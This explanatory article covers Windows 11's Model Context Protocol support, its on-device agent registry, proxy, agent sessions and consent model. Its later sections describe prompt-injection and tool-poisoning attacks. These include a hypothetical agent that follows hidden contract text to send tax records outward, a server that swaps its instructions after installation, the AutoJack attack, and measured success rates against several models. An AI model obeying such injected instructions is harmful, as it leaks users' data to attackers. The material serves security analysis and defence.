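# Native Model Context Protocol support in Windows 11 and its on-device agent registry

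## What did Microsoft announce in May 2025?

Native Model Context Protocol support in Windows 11 is a set of operating-system features that let AI agents find and use the functions of apps on a PC. Microsoft announced it on 19 May 2025 at Build, its yearly developer conference. The main features are a list, kept on each computer, of the programs that agents may use, and Windows software that manages access to those programs. Microsoft now calls the list the Windows on-device agent registry, and its documentation still carries a prerelease warning.

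### Agents, tool calls and MCP

An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user. The model only produces text, so the program around it turns some of that text into action, usually through tool calls. The program gives the model descriptions of functions, such as one that searches a folder or one that sends an email. When the model's output names a function and supplies values for it, the program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which can then answer the user or call another tool.

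Each connection between an AI app and a function needs code. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, published in November 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, complained that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. It introduced an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to solve this problem. Connecting ten AI apps to ten services separately can take a hundred pieces of integration code. With a shared protocol, each of the twenty programs only has to implement the protocol once.

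In MCP, the host is the AI application that the user works with, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is a component inside the host that talks to one server. The project's official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. The editor creates one client when it connects to a server run by the company Sentry, and another when it then connects to a server for local files.

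Suppose the user asks a host to find some holiday documents. The client has already sent the file server a `tools/list` request, and the server has returned the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one list for the model. The model picks a tool, the host intercepts that choice and routes it to the right client, and the client sends the server a message. Here is a simplified one, with an invented tool:

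```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_files",
    "arguments": { "folder": "Documents", "query": "vacation" }
  }
}
```

The server runs the search and sends back a result under the same number, so that the client can match the answer to the request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Flights.pdf, Hotel.docx" }]
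  }
}
```

The format is JSON-RPC, an older, general convention for asking another program to run a procedure. Under the current specification, every real request also includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, because the maintainers removed the opening handshake between client and server in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The basic structure of a tool call has stayed the same. JSON-RPC itself has no way to establish who is making a request or whether the user agreed to it.

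David Weston, Microsoft's vice president for enterprise and operating-system security, described MCP in Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) as "essentially JSON-RPC over HTTP" (HTTP is the protocol of the web). That description fits remote servers, but servers on the user's own machine commonly communicate over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives to every program. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) rules for this method, the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange lines of text. Clients should support this method whenever possible, according to the same rules. Local servers are the more important case for a desktop operating system because they run on the user's PC, alongside the user's files.

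### What Windows users could already do

Anthropic didn't need Microsoft's help to release MCP with support for local servers in Claude Desktop, its app for macOS and Windows. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) counted 13 example servers on launch day. His favourite let Claude read and change a SQLite database file on the user's computer.

To set up a server, the user had to edit a JSON configuration file by hand, which Willison called "pretty clunky". A Model Context Protocol debugging guide, written for macOS, shows a typical entry for a file server, containing the command that starts it, the package name and the full path of the folder to open. In 2024, an agent on a Windows PC could therefore search a folder if someone had entered its path in the configuration file.

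The entry worked only for the app whose file contained it, so a second AI app needed its own. Each app also handled permission in its own way, because the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) chapter leaves consent, connection permissions and security policy to the host. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) chapter recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, but it leaves the interface design to whoever builds the host. Two agents on one PC could therefore ask for permission in different ways, and the user's answers to one would not be available to the other.

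### The registry and the built-in servers

Microsoft set out its plan in *Advancing Windows for AI development* (2025), its main Windows post of the conference. An "MCP Registry for Windows" would let agents discover the MCP servers installed on a PC. Windows would also include servers for the file system, windowing (managing windows on the screen) and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows. Other developers could wrap features of their apps as MCP servers and offer them through the same registry.

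Microsoft described nearly all of this as planned. It promised selected partners a private preview in the following months, with agents' access to servers switched off by default.

Tom Warren of The Verge saw an early version of the feature at a press briefing and described it in *Windows is getting support for the USB-C of AI apps*, available from BusinessGhana. The agent was the Windows app of Perplexity, an AI search company. It queried the registry, found the Windows file-system server and connected to it. The user could then ask in plain words for all the files in the documents folder related to a vacation. Without the registry, the user would have had to select the folders or add the documents by hand.

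Claude Desktop could already work with files through MCP, but a person had to tell it which server to start. In the demonstration, the agent found the server through Windows, which was the new capability. The demonstration was prepared and used only one agent and one server, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would work in general.

Warren also saw early versions of the prompts that ask users to let an app use MCP, and they reminded him of User Account Control, the Windows Vista permission pop-ups that were widely mocked. Weston accepted the comparison. Weston told The Verge that removing the prompts would allow "autonomous attacks", while showing them too often would repeat the Vista problem. Weston expected Microsoft's designers to find a balance.

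Microsoft's post lists Anthropic, Perplexity, OpenAI and the design-software company Figma as partners integrating MCP functions into their Windows apps. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents unleashed in Windows with Model Context Protocol* (2025) and Zac Bowden's *Microsoft takes big step towards agentic Windows AI experiences* name only Anthropic, Figma and Perplexity. OpenAI may have joined the list late, or Microsoft may have added it to the post afterwards. Microsoft seems to have revised at least one of that day's posts, since DevClass' *MCP will be built into Windows to make an ‘agentic OS’* quotes Weston calling MCP's authentication standards "immature", while the post now uses "new". The partners' executives contributed statements about what they looked forward to, but none announced a finished product.

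### App Actions

App Actions were the furthest along of the features Microsoft announced. An App Action is a single function that an app registers with Windows, so that Windows or another app can offer it to the user at a suitable moment. Microsoft's *Bring your PWA closer to users with App Actions on Windows* (2025) gives the example of a user who selects text in an article and sends it to the note-taking app Goodnotes as a quick note, without switching windows. The Letter Two's *AI Agents Are Coming to Windows* (2025) suggests other uses, such as scheduling a meeting or searching PDFs for a keyword.

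According to Microsoft's *App Actions* documentation, a developer creates an app action by writing a JSON file that gives the action an identifier, a description and a list of inputs and outputs, with types such as Document, Photo and Text. The app must also have package identity, a verifiable identity that Windows gives to apps installed as packages. Windows reads the file and can then match the action to the content the user is working with. For example, Windows may offer an action that takes a photo as input when the user has selected a photo.

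According to Thurrott's *Build 2025*, Windows 11 version 24H2 already used App Actions for Click to Do, a feature for acting on text and images on the screen. Paint and Photos handled images, and Notepad handled text. At Build, Microsoft opened App Actions to outside developers and gave them the programming interfaces and a testing tool. It named Zoom, Filmora, Goodnotes, Todoist, Raycast, Pieces for Developers and Spark Mail as the first apps to adopt them.

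Microsoft promised to make App Actions available to agents too, as built-in MCP servers. Once a developer had described an action for Windows menus, agents could also call it as a tool. Apps could use each other's actions as well. DevClass imagined a single prompt being used to query some data, build an Excel spreadsheet with a chart, and email it to selected colleagues.

DevClass compared Microsoft's plan to the Component Object Model (COM), a long-standing Windows system that lets one program operate another. COM has a lower-level binary interface, so a programmer has to write the automation in advance, whereas MCP tools come with descriptions in ordinary language that a model can use to choose among them as it works. DevClass also noted that attackers widely abused two COM technologies, ActiveX in Internet Explorer and OLE Automation in Office.

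### Why put it in the operating system?

Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, told The Verge that Microsoft wanted agents to be "a part of the workload on the operating system". Two practical arguments support that goal, one stronger than the other.

The discovery argument for the registry is that agents should be able to find tools without custom integration. MCP alone already removes most of the custom code, but it leaves configuration. If five AI apps on a PC are each to use the same eight servers, somebody has to make forty entries in configuration files. With a shared registry, eight registrations are enough. This is convenient, but it saves less of the user's attention than it may seem to, because Weston also promised in the post that users would explicitly approve each pairing of a client with a tool, and a registry doesn't reduce the number of pairings.

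Microsoft also presented App Actions as a way for apps to be discovered. It wrote that developers had said staying "top of mind" with their users was critical to their growth. The registry's usefulness depends on the servers that those developers' apps add to it.

Microsoft's better argument is that Windows can give users and companies central control over agents. When every host handles its own permissions, a user can't see in one place what all the agents on a PC may do, and a company's IT department can't set one rule for all of them. Weston proposed sending MCP traffic through a Windows proxy between clients and servers, which could apply policy and consent, keep an audit record and let security software watch for attacks. An operating system is in a position to do this for all AI apps, whereas an ordinary app can't do it for its competitors.

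Weston wrote that *all* exchanges between clients and servers would pass through the proxy. But the protocol allows a host to start a local server directly, as Claude Desktop had done since 2024, which would bypass the proxy and its controls. Weston's post doesn't explain how Windows would prevent this.

### Other things called a registry

Weston wrote in the post that only servers that meet baseline security criteria "will be available in the Windows Registry", meaning the new list of MCP servers that Microsoft now calls the on-device registry. The phrase is confusing because "Windows Registry" is already the name of a decades-old part of Windows, which Microsoft defines as a database where applications and system components store their configuration data.

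Microsoft wrote only that agents would use the on-device registry to discover MCP servers already installed on the device, but SiliconANGLE reported that they would use it to "discover and download" servers. The registry is easy to confuse with online catalogues of MCP servers because Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub were also contributing to a design for public registries and had just joined MCP's steering committee.

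The official public catalogue followed in September 2025, when the Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened a preview of its MCP Registry. Anyone can consult the registry through a website or programming interface, and it holds descriptions of servers rather than the servers themselves. An entry might give a server's name and point to a package on npm, a large public store of JavaScript code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the maintainers check that a publisher controls the account or web domain in the server's name, and they can remove malicious entries, but they leave code scanning to the package stores and to the marketplaces that build on the catalogue. Microsoft planned stricter rules for Windows, where a server would have to meet a security baseline, including signed code, before agents could find it in the on-device registry.

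## How do the registry, proxy and isolated session work?

Under the plan Microsoft announced in May 2025, each server would run in isolation, with only the privileges it needed. The plan also included three other security controls: the proxy, user approval of each client-tool pair and a vetted registry.

Microsoft also set five requirements that a server would have to meet before it could appear in the registry:

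- The developer signs the server's code, so that Windows can trace its origin and block it later if necessary.
- The definitions of the server's tools stay the same while it runs.
- The server's exposed interfaces undergo security testing.
- The server has package identity.
- The server declares the privileges it requires.

Microsoft didn't specify who would do the security testing. It warned that the requirements could change and that the first, private preview might not enforce every control. The general release would enforce the controls by default.

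Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a public preview on 18 November 2025 for Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the features are off until an administrator turns them on for everyone who uses the PC. Microsoft's technical documentation for the registry describes this preview, which may no longer be central to the company's plans. Microsoft's more recent overview, *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, begins with Microsoft Execution Containers, a newer system for limiting what an agent's code can reach, and doesn't mention the registry.

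### Three ways to register a server

An agent connector is Microsoft's name for an MCP server that agents can use through Windows. According to Microsoft, a developer can register one as part of a packaged app, as an MCP bundle, or by hand. The choice of method affects whether Windows can contain the server by running it in an agent session, which is a separate Windows session with its own user account.

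Packaged apps have the fullest support. Windows registers the server when the user installs the app and unregisters it when the user uninstalls the app. The package is usually in the MSIX format, but a developer can also give package identity to an older app by building a package that refers to the app's existing files. For a production release, the developer needs a certificate that belongs to Microsoft's Trusted Root Program, according to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity*. Microsoft writes that packaged servers always run in an agent session in the preview. The server must also be a Windows executable (.exe), so a developer whose server is a script would have to convert or wrap it.

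An MCP bundle is a ZIP archive that holds a local server and a description of it. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project compares bundles to browser extensions because a user can install one with a single click in any compatible app. Bundles can't run in an agent session, so Windows leaves them out of the registry by default, according to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*. Users can include them for testing if they accept weaker protection. Support for bundles is weaker than developers might have expected, since Microsoft presented them and MSIX packages as equal options when it announced the preview.

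Developers can register a server by hand with odr.exe, the registry's command-line tool. Microsoft requires this method for remote servers, which are registered by web address. Windows can't put a remote server in an agent session because the server runs on another computer, but the proxy can still check and log its messages. The tool also accepts a description file for a local server. Windows probably doesn't isolate a local server registered this way, because Microsoft's rules for isolation require, among other things, registration through a package, but Microsoft doesn't say so explicitly.

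### The manifest and odr.exe

The description file is a manifest, written in JSON. A simplified manifest for an invented server looks like this:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": "0.1",
  "name": "recipe-server",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "description": "Searches the user's saved recipes",
  "author": { "name": "Example Kitchen" },
  "server": { "type": "binary", "entry_point": "RecipeServer.exe" },
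  "_meta": {
    "com.microsoft.windows": {
      "static_responses": {
        "tools/list": {
          "tools": [{
            "name": "find_recipe",
            "description": "Finds a recipe by ingredient",
            "inputSchema": {
              "type": "object",
              "properties": { "ingredient": { "type": "string" } }
            }
          }]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

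The upper half identifies the server and its program file. The Windows-specific `static_responses` part holds a copy of the response the server will send when a client requests its list of tools. Microsoft requires this copy to match the actual response exactly, including each tool's description and input and output formats.

The static list lets an agent see what a server offers without starting it, which saves time and avoids unnecessary consent prompts. Windows can also compare the list with the tools the server actually returns to detect whether they have changed since registration. Developers can change the definitions by updating the manifest along with the server.

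A packaged app also has a manifest for the whole app, where the developer declares the resources the server needs. Microsoft provides separate declarations for the Documents, Downloads, Pictures, Music and Videos folders.

Agents and users reach the registry through odr.exe. Microsoft documents commands to list, run, add, remove and configure servers. In an early test described in the blog post *Getting Started with MCP on Windows*, odr.exe failed with an obscure error until the blogger turned on the experimental features. It then listed the built-in file server and accepted a remote server from the software project Uno Platform. The tool didn't show the ID needed to remove that server, and the blogger found the ID only by trying to register the server a second time.

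### The built-in connectors

Microsoft announced two built-in connectors for the public preview. The File Explorer connector finds and manages files, and the System Settings connector changes settings such as dark mode. In March 2026, Origin's *ODR* (2026) reported 11 built-in servers.

Researchers at Origin, who study agents that operate computers, reverse engineered the Insider preview without access to its source code. They examined odr.exe and the Windows libraries it uses, then registered a sample server and used a debugger to follow what Windows did when a client tried to reach it. A short program they wrote counted 12 packaged servers on the PC, including their sample.

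Judging by their names, the 11 servers launch apps, manage windows, interpret what is in a window, change settings, search and organise files, report on apps and the system, troubleshoot problems and operate the screen magnifier. Origin didn't report testing each one, so the list is evidence that the servers exist but not that they all work. Microsoft also promised a server for the Windows Subsystem for Linux in May 2025, but none of the names matches it.

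The File Explorer connector is the best documented of them. Microsoft lists 11 tools for it, covering the Documents, Desktop, Downloads, Music, Videos and Pictures folders and the PC's public folders. Microsoft labels four as read-only, such as the one that reads a text file. It labels six as destructive because they change the file system, for example by moving a file, editing its text or creating a ZIP archive. The search tool has neither label, and no tool deletes files.

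### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a hotel confirmation in the Documents folder and move it to a Trips folder. Microsoft documents the assistant's part, but most of what is known about the internal checks comes from Origin. Origin traced its own sample server, but the File Explorer connector's registry entry directs clients to the same proxy.

1. The assistant runs `odr.exe list`. Windows returns a JSON list of the registered servers, with their tools and the commands that start them.
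2. The assistant chooses the File Explorer connector and runs its start command. The command launches odr.exe as a proxy, because Windows replaces a packaged server's own start command when it registers the server.
3. Windows identifies the program that is calling. It collects details such as the program's parent process, signing certificate, product name and package identity.
4. Windows checks its policies, including whether the server may run in the way the client requests. It also checks that the manifest has a valid static tool list.
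5. Windows looks for an earlier decision by this user about this assistant and this connector. If it finds none, it shows a prompt that names both and asks the user to allow or deny access.
6. If the user agrees, Windows starts the connector in an agent session. The proxy runs under the user's account, and the connector runs under the agent account.
7. The model calls `search_files` on the Documents folder. The agent account can't open the user's documents by default, so Windows asks the user for a separate permission to share files.
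8. The connector runs the search and returns the result through the proxy. The model then calls `move_file`, and Windows logs events along the way.

The assistant communicates with the proxy over standard input and output, as it would with any local MCP server, so developers can use an ordinary MCP client library.

Identifying the caller can be difficult because one program often starts another. In Origin's test, Windows treated the debugger as the client because the researchers had launched odr.exe from it. In the blogger's test, the Windows settings page listed the Terminal app as an agent because the blogger had typed the commands there. Two agents that a user starts from the same terminal might therefore share one set of permissions, though neither test checked this. Microsoft says that agents will need package identity in the stable release, which would make them easier to tell apart,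 but the preview doesn't require it.

Company administrators can also set policies for the fourth step. According to Microsoft, they can turn local or remote connectors on or off and set a minimum level of security. These policies are available only in Insider builds of the Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions of Windows, not in Pro.

Windows keeps the user's decisions in a database on the PC. Origin found that each record links a user, a client and a server, and can also specify a resource. A user who chooses to always allow a connection doesn't see the prompt again. Only SYSTEM, the account Windows uses to run its own services, can open the database, so an ordinary app can't give itself permission by editing it.

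Origin found about two dozen types of logged event. Windows records an event when, for example, an agent calls a tool, a program lists the servers or odr.exe starts. The researchers decoded one type in full, which records the client, the server and the outcome of a consent check. They didn't show what the event for a tool call contains. An administrator could learn from that event that the assistant had used the File Explorer connector, but perhaps not which file it had moved.

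### What a contained server can reach

According to Microsoft, a contained server has no direct access to the user's files, settings, credentials, or open apps and windows. It can run programs in its own session, read and write the agent account's files, and use the internet. Microsoft adds that agent accounts can open any folder available to everyone who signs in to the PC, such as the public folders.

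The agent session's isolation relies on the normal separation between user accounts in Windows. Origin found that the agent account was no different from any other account. Microsoft chose a separate session over a full virtual machine because a session is more efficient for common tasks.

Microsoft states that all servers provided by Windows run contained, but neither Microsoft nor Origin explains how some of the built-in connectors work under these limits. The System Settings connector is meant to change the user's settings, and others in Origin's list appear to manage the user's windows. Windows presumably makes those changes on the connectors' behalf.

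### Who receives permission to read files

The user grants file permission to the host, in this case the assistant, not to the server that asked for it. Microsoft warns that once the user agrees, every server the assistant uses gets the same access. If the assistant in the example also used the invented recipe server, that server could read the hotel confirmation too, and it could connect to the internet.

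In the first public preview builds, turning on the experimental features automatically gave agents read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft added a consent prompt in later builds. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reported that Microsoft explained the prompt in an update to its support page on 5 December 2025. Users can now choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. Each choice applies to all six folders, so a user can't share Documents and keep Pictures private.

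Developers, by contrast, declare folders one at a time. Microsoft doesn't explain whether a server that declared only Pictures could still open Documents after the user agreed.

### The promises compared with the preview

The clearest gap between the announcement and the preview is that the preview seems to lack approval for individual tools. The consent records that Origin examined list a client and a server but no tool, and the only resources they cover are files in the user's standard folders. The settings that Microsoft describes let users turn whole connectors on or off for each agent. So a user who allows the File Explorer connector for a search, and then shares the folders, seems to have also allowed it to move and edit files.

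An assistant can still ask for confirmation before it moves a file, but that depends on its developer. Origin may also have missed a Windows check on individual tools, since its researchers studied one preview version and wrote that the system goes much deeper than they had documented.

Microsoft originally promised that all MCP traffic would pass through the proxy, but by November 2025 it promised this only for connectors in the registry. Origin confirmed that developers don't have to register their servers, so assistants can still bypass the proxy.

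| Promise in May 2025 | Public preview | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy carries all MCP traffic | Origin saw the proxy at work for registered servers, but developers can leave servers unregistered | Partly |
| Users approve each client-tool pair | Origin found consent for each client and server, with a separate permission for files | No sign of approval for individual tools |
| The registry lists only servers that meet a baseline | Microsoft leaves out bundles by default, but developers can add a remote server by its address | Partly; no evidence that anyone reviews the servers |
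| Servers run in isolation | Origin saw its packaged server run under a separate account | Yes, for packaged servers |
| Developers sign their code | Microsoft requires a trusted certificate for production releases | Yes on paper; blocking of bad servers untested |
| Tool definitions stay fixed at runtime | Microsoft requires an exact match with the manifest; Origin saw Windows check that the static list was valid | Yes on paper; no reported test with a server that changed its tools |
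| Exposed interfaces undergo security testing | The testing guide from Microsoft covers only function and registration | Unknown |
| Servers have package identity | Microsoft requires it for containment | Yes, for contained servers |
| Servers declare their privileges | Microsoft has developers declare folders, but file permission extends to all of a host's servers | Partly |

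## What can go wrong, and how well do the controls address it?

In the May 2025 post, Weston listed eight threats to AI agents that Microsoft had identified from its own and outside security research. One comes from hostile content, four from unsafe servers, and three from weak identity checks or isolation.

### The eight threats

The threat from hostile content is cross-prompt injection (XPIA), in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or screen element and an agent that reads them follows them as if they came from the user. The model receives the user's request and the document as one body of text and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. In the Verge interview republished by BusinessGhana, Weston gave this as one reason Microsoft treats language models as untrusted.

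Weston listed four threats from servers:

- **Tool poisoning:** an unvetted or badly made server offers dangerous functions, or helps an attacker gain more privileges.
- **Limited security review:** developers release many servers quickly, with little checking.
- **Supply-chain attacks:** criminals use a public registry to distribute malware.
- **Command injection:** a server passes on input that it hasn't checked, and the computer runs part of it as a command.

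Some of these problems have already occurred outside Windows' registry. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let attackers run code by sending it crafted messages. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. The NSA also warns that in some software, an attacker's tool can run in place of the intended one if their names are similar.

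The last three threats concern identity and isolation. MCP makes authentication optional, and the NSA found that many implementations leave it out. An agent that runs with all of a user's privileges can leak passwords and access tokens. Without isolation, a compromised agent can affect everything the user has open. The Windows preview addresses excess privileges and poor isolation most directly, because a contained server runs under another account. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) adds that a separate session keeps an agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices.

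### From hidden instructions to running code

Weston warned that cross-prompt injection could lead to a "confused deputy" attack, in which a program misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A stranger who emails a document to a user can't open the user's files, but the user's agent may be able to. If hidden text in the document gets the agent to open a file and send it elsewhere, access controls treat this as an authorised agent using its permissions, because they check which program is making the request.

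The damage from prompt injection depends on what the agent can do. Weston wrote that in a simple chat app, it might make the model break its rules or leak data from its memory, but with MCP it could lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's computer. With MCP, the model's output selects tools and supplies their inputs, so an attacker who controls the output also controls the tools. A tool that writes files and another that launches programs may be enough to run code of the attacker's choice.

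Microsoft's *AutoJack* (2026) later demonstrated a related attack on AutoGen Studio, a program for building agents. An agent on a developer's PC opens a malicious web page, which connects to AutoGen Studio on the same machine and supplies a command. AutoGen Studio then runs the command under the developer's account, as if it were starting an MCP server. AutoGen Studio had no list of permitted programs, so it accepted even PowerShell, the Windows command tool. The attack didn't involve the Windows agent registry, but it shows that a browsing agent can give a web page a route to programs on the PC.

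### A hypothetical case

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's contract in the Documents folder. The contract contains hidden instructions for agents to find the user's tax records and send them to an outside address. The user has already allowed the assistant to use two contained servers, the File Explorer connector and one that sends and receives web data, and has chosen to always allow the assistant access to files.

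The assistant reads the contract through the File Explorer connector. If the model follows the hidden text, it searches for the tax records, opens one and passes the contents to the web server, which sends them to the attacker. Neither server is malicious, and both work as described.

This attack does not require breaking any Windows control. The table is an inference from Microsoft's documentation and Origin's inspection, neither of which reports a test of such an attack.

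| Control | What it would stop | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental features off by default | The attack through registered servers, if no administrator has turned the features on | Everything below, once they are on |
| Code signing and package identity | Servers from untraceable developers | Misuse of honest, signed servers |
| Fixed tool definitions | A server that changes its tools while running | Harmful use of the original tools |
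| Consent for each client and server | Use of a server that the user refuses | Harmful calls to a server that the user has allowed |
| File permission | Access to the six personal folders, if the user refuses | Access to all six, once the user agrees |
| Agent session | Direct access to credentials, open apps and most other files | The shared folders and the internet |
| Proxy and logs | Connections that break an administrator's policy | Harmful calls within an allowed connection, as far as Origin's findings show |

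Isolation would still limit the damage, but many people keep their most private documents in the six folders.

Microsoft's stated principles are stricter than the preview. Microsoft writes on its support page that users should approve all requests for their data and all actions, and that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Permanent access to six folders doesn't fit that description. A prompt that named the tax record and its destination would give the user a real chance to stop the transfer.

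Restricting outgoing connections would also help. The NSA recommends a filter that allows only specified addresses, whereas Microsoft lets contained servers use the internet. Microsoft's newer containment system can limit an agent's network access, but data can still leak through approved sites. The NSA describes a case in which tools with broad access to GitHub, a site for sharing code, could copy private material into public projects, and a filter that allowed GitHub would not have prevented this.

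### Fixed descriptions can still mislead

Weston wrote that the five server requirements would prevent "classes of attack like tool poisoning". Researchers often use "tool poisoning" more narrowly than Microsoft does, to mean hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. A developer can sign such a description, put it in the manifest and never change it, in which case Windows would check that the server keeps offering the same malicious text.

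Two studies measured how often models obey these instructions. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 1,348 test cases built from 45 real servers with 353 tools. In each case, the researchers gave the model an ordinary request and a poisoned tool description alongside the legitimate ones, then recorded which tool it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model chose a legitimate tool for the harmful action, such as an ordinary file tool to read a private key.

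The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases.

The poisoned tool never ran in these attacks, so isolating its server wouldn't have helped. In Windows, an agent can read a server's tool descriptions from the registry without starting the server, so a poisoned description might reach the model before the user has approved anything. An access check may prevent some of this. Origin recorded one while Windows was assembling the list of servers, but didn't test whether it hides servers that the user hasn't yet approved.

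Liu, Tang and colleagues (*When the Manual Lies*, 2026) let agents carry out the attacks in a sandbox and looked for evidence such as new files. They ran 32 cases five times on each of eight models. The average attack success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The models also completed at least 91% of the users' original requests on average, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

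These rates are probably higher than Wang and colleagues' partly because that study counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the agent could use that tool to do the damage.

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of delivering the instructions. Attacks that used a new tool with a malicious description succeeded in 82.8% of runs, and attacks that altered the description of a familiar tool succeeded in 95.2%. Fixed definitions don't address the new tool. They would catch the altered one if the server changed its description while running, but an attacker who controlled the developer's releases could publish an update with a matching manifest.

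The percentages show that developers couldn't rely on the tested models to resist attacks, which supports Microsoft's decision to treat models as untrusted. They don't predict how a current model would behave in Windows, because neither study tested the Windows registry and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Weston also mentioned future defences, including "prompt isolation and dual-LLM validation", but didn't explain how they would work, though the second term suggests that one model would check another. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard, a filter based on the LlamaGuard screening model. With the filter, the attack rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filter didn't appear to help Gemini, but the rise amounts to about three of its 160 runs and could easily be chance, so it is weak support for their conclusion that such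 filters can be counterproductive.

### Servers that Windows can't contain

An agent session protects the PC from a local server, but it can't control what a remote server does with the data it receives. The operator can store the data, pass it on or change the server's software. The NSA advises organisations to use a local server whenever they process private data. Origin found that Windows allows remote connectors unless an administrator blocks them.

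Fixed definitions may also offer little protection with remote servers. The registry entry for Origin's remote test server contained a name, a description and a web address, but no list of tools. Windows therefore seems to have no approved list to compare with the tools the server offers later. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new instruction made the AI app expose the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server.

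Unregistered local servers also avoid the controls. An AI app that starts one directly normally runs it under the user's account, as AutoGen Studio did with the attacker's command in Microsoft's demonstration. Developers may prefer to start servers this way because they can skip the packaging that containment requires.

Companies therefore can't treat the registry as a full inventory of the MCP servers on their PCs. The NSA recommends regular network scans for unauthorised servers. These scans could find some servers missing from the registry, but they may miss local servers that communicate only through standard input and output.

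### What users agree to

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, doubts that user consent and agent autonomy can be combined. In a conference talk with Signal's Udbhav Tiwari, transcribed in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Whittaker gave the example of an agent that books a trip from Paris to Berlin and might make hundreds of requests to other services. Whittaker argued that if it asked the user about each request, it would no longer be an agent, and the prompts would become as annoying as cookie pop-ups. Without the prompts, the user would have agreed to a goal without knowing how the agent would pursue it.

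Whittaker was discussing agents in general, but the same choice applies to the Windows preview. Most of its prompts cover broad permissions, such as whether an assistant may use a particular server. The user in the hypothetical case could have read every prompt carefully and still not foreseen the leak, because the danger came from combining file access with internet access.

A permanent permission may also still apply after the software the user approved has changed. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities without another request for consent. In Origin's test, Windows identified the server by a package name and server name, without a version number. An updated server might therefore keep the old permission, though Origin didn't test an update.

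Weston had already acknowledged the danger of too many prompts, and more prompts about reading files probably wouldn't help much. Windows could instead prompt the user only for a few serious actions, such as sending a private file to a new destination. The proxy is well placed to do this for registered servers, but it would have to recognise that the outgoing data came from a private file.

### Criticism of the MCP design

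Most press criticism concerns Windows agents in general, but DevClass addressed the MCP plan itself, comparing it with older Windows automation systems that attackers had abused. DevClass welcomed Microsoft's emphasis on security but expected developers and businesses to be wary. Microsoft's Weston told The Verge that the company had "a solid set of foundations" for building the feature securely.

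The NSA's guidance covers MCP as a whole and doesn't assess Windows. Parts of Microsoft's approach match its recommendations to sandbox tools, limit their privileges and log their use. But Microsoft's design also depends on a security proxy, and the NSA says that such proxies for MCP are limited and still maturing, and should be "used with caution". The NSA also wants logs to include the exact parameters of every tool call. Origin judged the logging in Windows "more than sufficient", but didn't show that the logs contain those parameters.

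### Criticism of agents in Windows

In November 2025, Microsoft's support page for experimental agentic features attracted wide attention. Microsoft warned on the page that cross-prompt injection could lead to stolen data or malware. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quoted the page's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". Microsoft has since softened this advice and now recommends that users read the information on the page and understand the implications.

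Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) had already used almost the same sentence about cross-prompt injection in October, and Weston had used it in May. The November coverage mainly brought the warning to ordinary users, as Microsoft was releasing the first preview builds.

Privacy Guides' *Windows Announces “Experimental Agentic Features,” Admits Potential for Prompt Injection and Malware* (2025) argued that agents could always do something the user didn't want, despite Microsoft's efforts to isolate them. It compared the situation to Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots and makes them searchable. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sparks Security Fight Over AI Agents*, the gaming site Rock Paper Shotgun wasn't reassured by a feature that was safe only while switched off. Microsoft's support page responds to such concerns by describing separate agent accounts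 and limited access, and by promising more detailed controls before general release. These measures limit what an agent can reach if it is deceived, but they don't stop it from being deceived.

Signal's Meredith Whittaker objects to building agents into operating systems at all. In an interview for *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025), she called the way companies were doing it "very reckless". Signal encrypts messages between devices, but an agent that can read them on the user's own device makes that protection much less useful. In The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she said that a Copilot agent with access to Signal, a browser and a credit card would be "a kind of a backdoor".

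Neither article includes a reply from Microsoft, but the company had taken the opposite position when it announced the public preview. It argued that apps alone couldn't provide the necessary security, consent and control, and that agents needed "OS-level integration". Both arguments have some force. Windows can restrict agents from many companies, which Signal can't do, but Signal depends on Windows, and its users lose their privacy if Windows gives an agent too much access.

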